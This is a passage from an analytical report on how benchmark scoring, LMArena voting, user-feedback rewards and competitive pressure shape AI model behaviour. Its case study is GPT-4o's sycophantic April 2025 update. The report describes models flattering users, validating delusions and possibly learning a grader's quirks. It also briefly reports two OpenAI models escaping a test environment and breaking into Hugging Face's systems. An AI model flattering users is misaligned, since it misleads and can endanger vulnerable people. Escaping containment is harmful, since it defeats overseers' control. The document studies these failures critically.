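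The other eight tests don't explicitly penalize a wrong answer more than no answer. HLE-Diamond, which replaced Humanity's Last Exam in the Index and has a weight of 10%, still scores both as zero. Half of its 1,000 questions test knowledge, as AA-Omniscience does. Guessing raises a model's score on HLE-Diamond but lowers it on AA-Omniscience, and the model has no information about which scoring rule applies unless the question states it.

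Some tests of practical work now give no credit when a model makes a serious mistake. In a version of the legal benchmark Harvey LAB, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. AutomationBench-AA, which tests business software tasks, gives zero if the model does something the task forbids. These rules encourage a model to leave a doubtful claim out of an otherwise sound document, but not to decline a task it will probably fail, because declining also earns zero.

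### Rankings based on votes

None of these tests measures sycophancy, because a neutrally worded question about law or medicine contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Agreement and a confident manner are more likely to raise a model's score on a leaderboard where users vote for the reply they prefer.

The best-known leaderboard is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where users choose between replies from two unnamed models. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also common in RLHF. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival.

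*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that LMArena had let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Singh and colleagues also entered several of their own models on the real leaderboard and found that a company could gain an advantage even by testing identical versions.

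Part of the advantage is luck. Suppose ten identical versions each get a score with a random error of about 10 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 15 points too high. New votes after the launch would gradually correct this error. If the versions differ, however, the company will tend to choose the one that voters like most, and more votes will confirm the choice. Choosing a version this way is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of single replies, and it favours whatever sways voters, whether accuracy, charm or a confident tone.

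Singh and colleagues also found that LMArena showed proprietary models to users more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, which gave the developers of proprietary models more data on what voters like.

Meta's Llama 4 became the most public example in April 2025. Meta advertised a score of 1417, which ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard, but the score came from an experimental chat version that differed from the model people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised for human preference. It updated its rules and published more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons. Many of the version's replies were long, chatty and full of emojis. When the downloadable version was added to the leaderboard, it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o.

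LMArena disputed *The Leaderboard Illusion*, saying that it had described its private testing publicly, that all companies were welcome to submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody could use. That is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, but companies still gain an advantage by choosing the best of many versions.

LMArena began correcting for style in 2024. It added the length of a reply and its use of headings, lists and bold text to its statistical model, estimated how much each affected votes, and subtracted those effects. The correction can't separate longer replies that won because they looked thorough from those that won because they were more useful. It also doesn't correct for an assured tone or agreement with the user, which don't depend on length or formatting.

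Voters on such leaderboards can often check a joke, a translation or a short piece of code, and their votes on those prompts probably reflect quality fairly well. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence when it concludes that the leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users. On a question such as Kalai's birthday, however, most voters can only compare how convincing two dates look.

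### Why comparing released models can't isolate incentives

These rankings don't show whether Google's incentives reward caution or OpenAI's reward guessing, because the companies' models differ in too many ways at once. Larger models tend to recall more facts, and Artificial Analysis suggested that size and training compute might explain why Grok 4 led on accuracy in November 2025. A model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to miss, and those are probably the hardest ones, so its hallucination rate can change even if its tendency to guess doesn't.

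A score sometimes reflects more than one model. When Claude Fable 5 was tested on AA-Omniscience, 9% of the questions went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic's safeguards redirect requests they flag as risky, whether or not Fable 5 knows the answer.

Comparing successive models from one company removes some, but not all, of these differences. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 88% on the first version of the test, and Gemini 4 has one of 4% on the second. Google faced investors and strong rivals throughout, so commercial pressure evidently doesn't prevent a company from releasing a cautious model. But Google could have achieved the drop by changing its rewards, its training data or the instructions it gives the model, and we can't tell which from the scores.

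## Case study: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Internal accounts can sometimes explain why a company released one version of a model instead of another, which benchmark scores can't. The best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published its own account on 2 May 2025. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clearly staff saw the problem before launch.

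### A new reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to GPT-4o's training separately and then combines them into one update. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback from users, to its memory of earlier conversations and to the freshness of its data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

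Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs data scores the flattering reply 0.3 higher. If the thumbs data gets 30% of the weight, the honest reply still leads by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.05. A second change then halves the honest reply's lead on the main signal to 0.1. That change alone would leave the honest reply ahead by 0.1, but with both changes the flattering reply leads by 0.02.

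OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They report that teams at the company found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account includes a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so the size of that reward's effect is unknown. OpenAI also noticed that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

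Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o long before April 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a reposted version of the article, gives more detail. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the original GPT-4o on their choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LMArena. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

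### The evidence before launch

Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and kept a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return rates had by then become an important measure for the product team led by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

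User approval could therefore have influenced HH twice, first through the training reward based on thumbs ratings and then through the choice between candidates. Even without that reward, picking the most popular candidate could have favoured flattery, as choosing among privately tested versions can on LMArena.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before users see it, also looked good. The main warning came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

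The accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but in that case the problem was partly that a known concern didn't reach the people making the decision.

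None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's decision-makers therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against the testers' impressions. They launched because of the positive signals from users, and the company later called this the wrong decision. Neither account mentions a deadline or shortened testing, so the case is better evidence that users' approval outweighed expert doubts than that OpenAI rushed the release.

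### Release, rollback and GG

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the update, HH, as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The notes didn't mention the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. HH was the default for only a few days.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing HH |
| Friday 25 April | The release reached all users |
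| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | The release notes recorded the reversal |

Users had started complaining right away. One jokingly pitched a café serving soggy cereal, and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential.

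The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, described it as having "more balanced behavior". But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

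OpenAI introduced the extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the April update, so that reward can't have caused the sycophancy in GG. It may have made an existing problem worse. Earlier training on users' choices is one plausible source of that problem.

GG also had more time to affect people. Apart from a change to how GPT-4o called its image generator, the release notes list no updates to the model before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company adjusted the system prompt of the version left in use, but that such adjustments affect a model's answers less than retraining does. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis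 or how much sycophancy contributed, but they make the decision to keep GG look more serious than the four-day episode with HH.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and improve its offline evaluations.

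OpenAI introduced a sycophancy test with GPT-5, scoring the model's responses and using the scores as a reward signal in training. So developers can evidently reward a model for being less agreeable as well as for pleasing users. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced both the training reward and the test scores. If it did, the model may have learned some of the grader's quirks, and the scores would exaggerate the improvement.

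In October 2025, OpenAI added new evaluation sets after working with more than 170 mental health experts. By August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for ChatGPT's new default models, included tests of emotional reliance and mental health but no separate sycophancy test.

It is harder to tell whether behaviour problems now block launches, because a blocked launch may never become public. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week of releasing it, after automated monitoring found more flagged content, but this was too late to block the launch. The August 2026 report describes a case closer to HH. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7% for the previous default model. OpenAI launched it anyway, because online experiments had shown no increase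 in undesirable responses. OpenAI had again given more weight to evidence from real use than to a warning from before launch, but this time it had looked for harmful responses, which is a better safeguard than asking whether users liked the model.

For the smaller promises, the evidence comes from the OpenAI release notes, from Hill and Valentino-DeVries and from the Journal article that Low reposted.

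| Promise | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Let users choose between several personalities | ChatGPT began to offer options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly" |
| Explain the known limitations of each update | The notes for a June 2025 voice update did so, but those for a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 did not |
| Offer an optional "alpha" test before some launches | Release notes up to May 2026 mention no such test |
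| Give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction | OpenAI said it had kept user feedback from becoming too powerful in training, but gave no weights |

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would help only if OpenAI measured it well. HH already did well on daily return rates, which reflect a longer period than a thumbs-up rating but can also rise because people enjoy flattery.

### The backlash against a cooler chatbot

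GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and OpenAI's other chat models on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, and three days later Altman said GPT-4o would return. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, including one who credited it with helping them through anxiety and depression. Others complained about broken workflows or suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to cheaper models. So users were objecting both to the change in tone and to losing a familiar product without warning.

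OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer too. According to Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*, the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This is plausible, since a friendly model can still correct mistakes, but the warmth experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers should also check whether a friendlier model makes more factual errors.

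In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said the company was facing the greatest competitive pressure it ever had and wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. According to the article reposted by Low, OpenAI had also used the label in the spring for its effort to fix sycophancy.

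OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company wants to help users reach their goals, and watches whether they return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits often do show this, but people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues also said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic chatbot, and OpenAI had just withdrawn a version with a higher return rate. The company can't use a target for daily users to tell healthy engagement from unhealthy engagement unless it also measures what users get from their visits.

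### The "code red" memo

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed through its own sources that he had called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and would delay other work. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later discussed the code red on the record, saying that the company had made such declarations before to focus staff on a single goal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

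The memo's existence is therefore well established, but its wording about users is less well supported. In the Journal, Schechner and colleagues quote Altman as asking for "better use of user signals", which they say includes one-click feedback. The fuller text reposted by Low gives the top of LMArena as an example of where OpenAI should be. The Journal's direct quotations are good evidence, but Bloomberg's report doesn't corroborate them. It said Altman didn't specify exactly which fixes to prioritise.

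If the quotations are accurate, an executive responded to a competitor by asking for more use of the kind of feedback that had contributed to HH. The Journal also reported that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of that approach. A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. Executives also overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release that month.

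Later updates didn't all move towards flattery. OpenAI's release notes describe a more conversational GPT-5.2 in January 2026 and a more measured tone in February. In March, OpenAI used user feedback to reduce both "overly declarative phrasing" and unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3. Removing a pointless caveat improves an answer, but users may find a justified warning just as annoying, so a company can't rely on complaints alone to decide which caveats to cut.

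### GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but let business and education customers keep it in customised chatbots until 3 April. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calculates that this could be about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. Some of these users tried to recreate the model through OpenAI's service for software developers.

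The 0.1% share suggests that most users didn't need GPT-4o's personality to keep using ChatGPT. But after August 2025 only paying customers could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it, so the figure understates how many people might have chosen it if it had been free. OpenAI also wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the later models kept part of what those supporters wanted.

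### From competition to a reward

For April 2025, the best-supported link is between user metrics and the launch, because both OpenAI's account and the employees' interviews describe it. Investors are harder to connect to that decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe enormous pressure on OpenAI to justify its valuation, but they cite no investor message or growth target that influenced the choice of HH. In the Code Orange memo, an executive responded to competition with a growth target, and the code red memo apparently added an instruction about user signals. Neither memo shows that OpenAI then changed a training reward.

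We also can't tell from one company's case how often popularity outweighs testers' doubts. Reporters investigated HH because it failed in public, whereas a launch that testers stopped would probably attract no attention. Milder sycophancy can go unnoticed too. GG had been in use for about four weeks before HH replaced it, and OpenAI still considered it good enough to restore.

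## Company and investor records: does competition shorten testing?

Neither account of OpenAI's April 2025 update mentions a deadline. But some OpenAI employees have blamed deadlines for rushed safety tests before other launches, and several American states have made similar claims in court. Their claims imply that a company will test a model for less time if it expects to lose customers to a faster rival. Economic theory supports this only under certain conditions.

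### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to drill the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, factory workers paid per item may make more items but of lower quality, or take poor care of the machines.

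In the main version of the model, an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of another, so a bonus for one task draws hours away from the rest. Suppose an engineer at an AI company earns a bonus for each feature that ships on time and nothing for testing. Each hour of testing is then an hour not spent earning the bonus, even if the company would gain more from the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for time.

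AI companies can easily count users, compare benchmark scores and see whether a launch was on time, but they can't count the accidents that an extra week of testing prevented. A growth target, such as the one in OpenAI's Code Orange memo, could therefore draw effort away from testing even if the executive who set it cared about both growth and testing.

One remedy in the model is to give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A separate safety team divides the work this way, but it still competes with product teams for time and computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to work on the risks of far more advanced AI. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites sources who say the company never provided it.

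### A race to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

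A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, all choose the same safety level, and none knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The lower safety level also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

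s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. The table shows the chance of disaster, 1 − s, when μ = 1.

| Number of teams | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster can become more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. In their model, with two teams and an enmity of 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader who knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut safety. Public leaderboards give AI companies this kind of information.

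Chatbot companies face a somewhat different race. They release new models every few months, several can earn money at once, and most failures are far smaller than a disaster that ruins everyone. A simpler, hypothetical game is closer to their situation.

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 10. If they test for the same length of time, they get 5 each. If one tests for less time, it releases first and gets 9, and the other gets 1. A model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident after full testing and a 20% chance after short testing. The table shows a company's expected earnings after subtracting the expected cost of accidents.

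| Cost of an accident | The company's choice | Rival tests fully | Rival tests briefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full testing | 4.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | Short testing | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| 30 | Full testing | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 30 | Short testing | 3 | −1 |

If an accident costs a company 1, each company earns more by testing briefly, whatever its rival does. Both therefore test briefly and earn 4.8 each, although they would earn 4.95 each if both tested fully. Raising the cost of an accident to 30 makes full testing more profitable, whatever the rival does.

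Short testing always adds 4 to sales and 15 percentage points to the risk of an accident, so full testing pays if an accident costs the company more than 4/0.15, or about 27. If the faster company won only 6 of the 10, that threshold would fall to about 7. Harm to users affects the company's choice only if the company pays for it, for example through lost customers, fines or damages. Competition should therefore shorten testing most where customers strongly favour the first to release and companies pay little of the cost of an accident.

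### One week for GPT-4o, days for o3

The best-documented case of compressed testing is the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, a year before the sycophantic update. In a Washington Post article that July, republished by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and testers did the evaluations in a single week.

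A representative of the preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "not the best way to do it". In April he had agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

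The fallback plan let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a version that had failed. Still, the advisers who review the results before a launch had little time to analyse them. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, and the Post didn't report any danger that the tests had missed. The article is good evidence that a deadline compressed the testing, but not that GPT-4o was less safe as a result. The Post also didn't explain why OpenAI chose that date.

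The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises an April 2025 Financial Times article that reported a much larger reduction. GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days to evaluate o3, a later model. Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Unlike the Post's article, the Financial Times article ties the shorter testing directly to competition, although it relies on unnamed sources.

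The number of days is a crude measure, because automated tests can cover in hours what would take people weeks. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to gains from automation. But automation doesn't explain why the company left out some tests. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, which include training a model further to see how dangerous it could become, but according to the Financial Times, it had run them only on older, less capable models.

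METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had early access to OpenAI's o3. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores. A hurried test can therefore underestimate a model's abilities. METR's comment supports the claim that testing was short, but not that competition was the reason.

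Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in late March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations, until mid-April. Google may have finished its tests before the release and written them up afterwards, so a late model card is weak evidence of rushed testing. Still, people used the model for about three weeks without being able to read the test results.

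These reports mostly concern catastrophic risks, not overconfidence or sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test in April 2025, so running the same tests for longer might not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The revised framework also no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to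 a danger that another company had already created.

In the two-company game, a company with such a clause tests fully for as long as its rival does. The clause could protect testing, because a company that cuts its testing can expect the other to follow, and would then soon earn 4.8 instead of 8.8. But it could also let one careless company lower standards at all the others.

The clause may be changed or removed. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's rules required it to pause their development.

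The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, the important question is whether the people who assess risks are now also responsible for launch dates, because that would give them more reason to finish quickly.

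### What investors ask for and react to

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, attached a condition to its $40 billion investment in OpenAI. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), half the money depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026. SoftBank's 2025 announcement tied the money to OpenAI restructuring by the end of that year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025.

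This is strong evidence that an investor influenced how OpenAI was organised, but the condition included nothing about release dates or testing. A profit cap can weaken the incentive to race. If investors in the two-company game could never receive more than 5, they would gain nothing extra when their company won 9. But OpenAI's original cap was a hundred times the sum invested, so it probably had little effect on the timing of any single launch.

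Executives who need money may also exaggerate what their AI can do. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas were doing it by hand. A year earlier, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that they had made false claims about their use of AI. These cases concern what executives said about their products, not how confident a model sounds. They also don't show that testing was shortened, because none of them involves a company that rushed a launch to deliver what it had promised investors.

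Investors can also pressure a company by selling its shares. On 8 February 2023, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after Reuters pointed out an error in an advertisement for Bard, Google's new chatbot. Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier.

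Investors may have been punishing Google for a confident mistake, or they may have been reacting to signs that it was falling behind, since Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology the day before. More testing might have caught the error, but a later launch would have left Google further behind Microsoft. One fall in the share price can't show which explanation is right. Comparing it with how investors reacted to an error by a company that was clearly ahead, and to a delay that involved no error, would help. If investors punish both errors and delays, share prices give executives no clear reason to test for longer.

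### The Florida and eight-state lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its consumer protection law on 1 June 2026. The complaint cites GPT-4o's launch as the main example of OpenAI putting profit before safety, and goes further than the Post's article.

| Allegation about GPT-4o's launch | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tested the model for one week | The Post's sources and the preparedness team's representative agree |
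| The model needed months of testing | The complaint gives no source, and the representative said that a week was enough |
| OpenAI moved the launch to the day before Google's | GPT-4o did appear a day before Google's annual conference, but the complaint gives no source for a change of date |
| Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time | The complaint gives no source |

The third allegation is unproven, but if true, it would be some of the most direct evidence that a rival's plans shortened testing. Apart from OpenAI's and Altman's public statements, the Florida Attorney General makes these claims "upon information and belief", meaning the state believes them but doesn't claim to know them first-hand. The complaint also leaves out the fallback plan.

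Florida also alleges that OpenAI advertises ChatGPT as a reliable aid for health, business and other matters without disclosing that it can be wrong. The state further alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic so that people would talk to it for longer and buy subscriptions.

Florida's main example is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Brooks that he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that the chatbot had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The example shows that sycophancy can help sell a subscription, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI intended this. The company's own account of April 2025 describes a badly balanced reward rather than a plan. OpenAI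 hadn't responded to the suit when the Associated Press published *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) that day.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. They also accuse it of moving from one release to the next without enough safety testing and of using sycophancy to increase engagement. The states have the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the eight suits don't amount to eight independent investigations.

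OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). In a longer version of the statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company added that "no system can be perfect" and called for industry-wide policies. OpenAI did not address the claim about rushed testing in either version.

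The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. Large penalties would make an accident more expensive for OpenAI, which is what makes full testing worthwhile in the two-company game.

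### Companies that held back

Competition hasn't always led to a quick release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, citing a large increase in its hacking ability. Those organisations could use it to secure their software before others had access to anything similar. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, so the restriction had a plausible safety reason.

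Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on 9 June, with added safeguards, after holding back for about two months. A company with a long lead can delay more easily than one that is level with its rivals or behind them, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic would do in a closer race.

OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after the Hugging Face incident, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, which meant that it needed stronger safeguards. The company began releasing Astra within days. The pause shows that safety concerns can interrupt training even at a company under heavy competitive pressure, but it didn't delay Astra's release for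 long.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become widespread until companies had common safety standards. Kahn points out that this is in tension with Pachocki's argument that the world needs much smarter models quickly to build defences.

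OpenAI has since proposed shared safety checks, arguing that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind and describing its own pause as a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The two-company game has the same problem when accidents do the companies little harm, because each would be better off if both tested fully but neither wants to be the only one. OpenAI would also benefit from rules that slow its rivals, so its statement isn't neutral evidence of how strong the pressure is.

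An agreement between companies could solve the problem, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Companies can publicly support the same policy without agreeing to carry it out together, but the suit could still make them more reluctant to coordinate on testing.

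### What would have happened without the rival

Leaks and lawsuits tend to concern launches that upset somebody. If a company postponed a model for another month of tests, its employees would have little reason to tell a reporter. The public record therefore probably overstates how often companies rush, although strict confidentiality agreements could keep some rushed launches secret.

Even a well-documented case rarely shows what the company would otherwise have done. Without Google's upcoming conference, OpenAI might have tested GPT-4o for a month, or kept the same date for some other reason. An internal message written before the launch would be better evidence than an employee's later recollection, because its writer couldn't have known how the launch would turn out. The most useful message would give the original testing schedule, the new one and the reason for the change.

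The lawsuits could produce such records. Investigators could list each launch, when the company learned of a rival's plans, and how many days of testing it had scheduled before and after learning of them. If, for example, a company cut its planned testing from an average of 20 days to 8 after news of a rival's launch, but kept to its schedule otherwise, competition would be the most likely cause. Investigators would also have to compare the problems that appeared after each release to find out whether the lost days mattered.

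## Training trials: does rewarding calibration work?

More time for testing can help a company notice that a model is overconfident, but to fix the problem it has to change what training rewards. Researchers have tried scoring how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and penalising wrong answers more than abstentions. So far they have trained only small open models this way, with roughly 2 to 30 billion parameters, none of them near the frontier.

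### Why the Brier score rewards honest confidence

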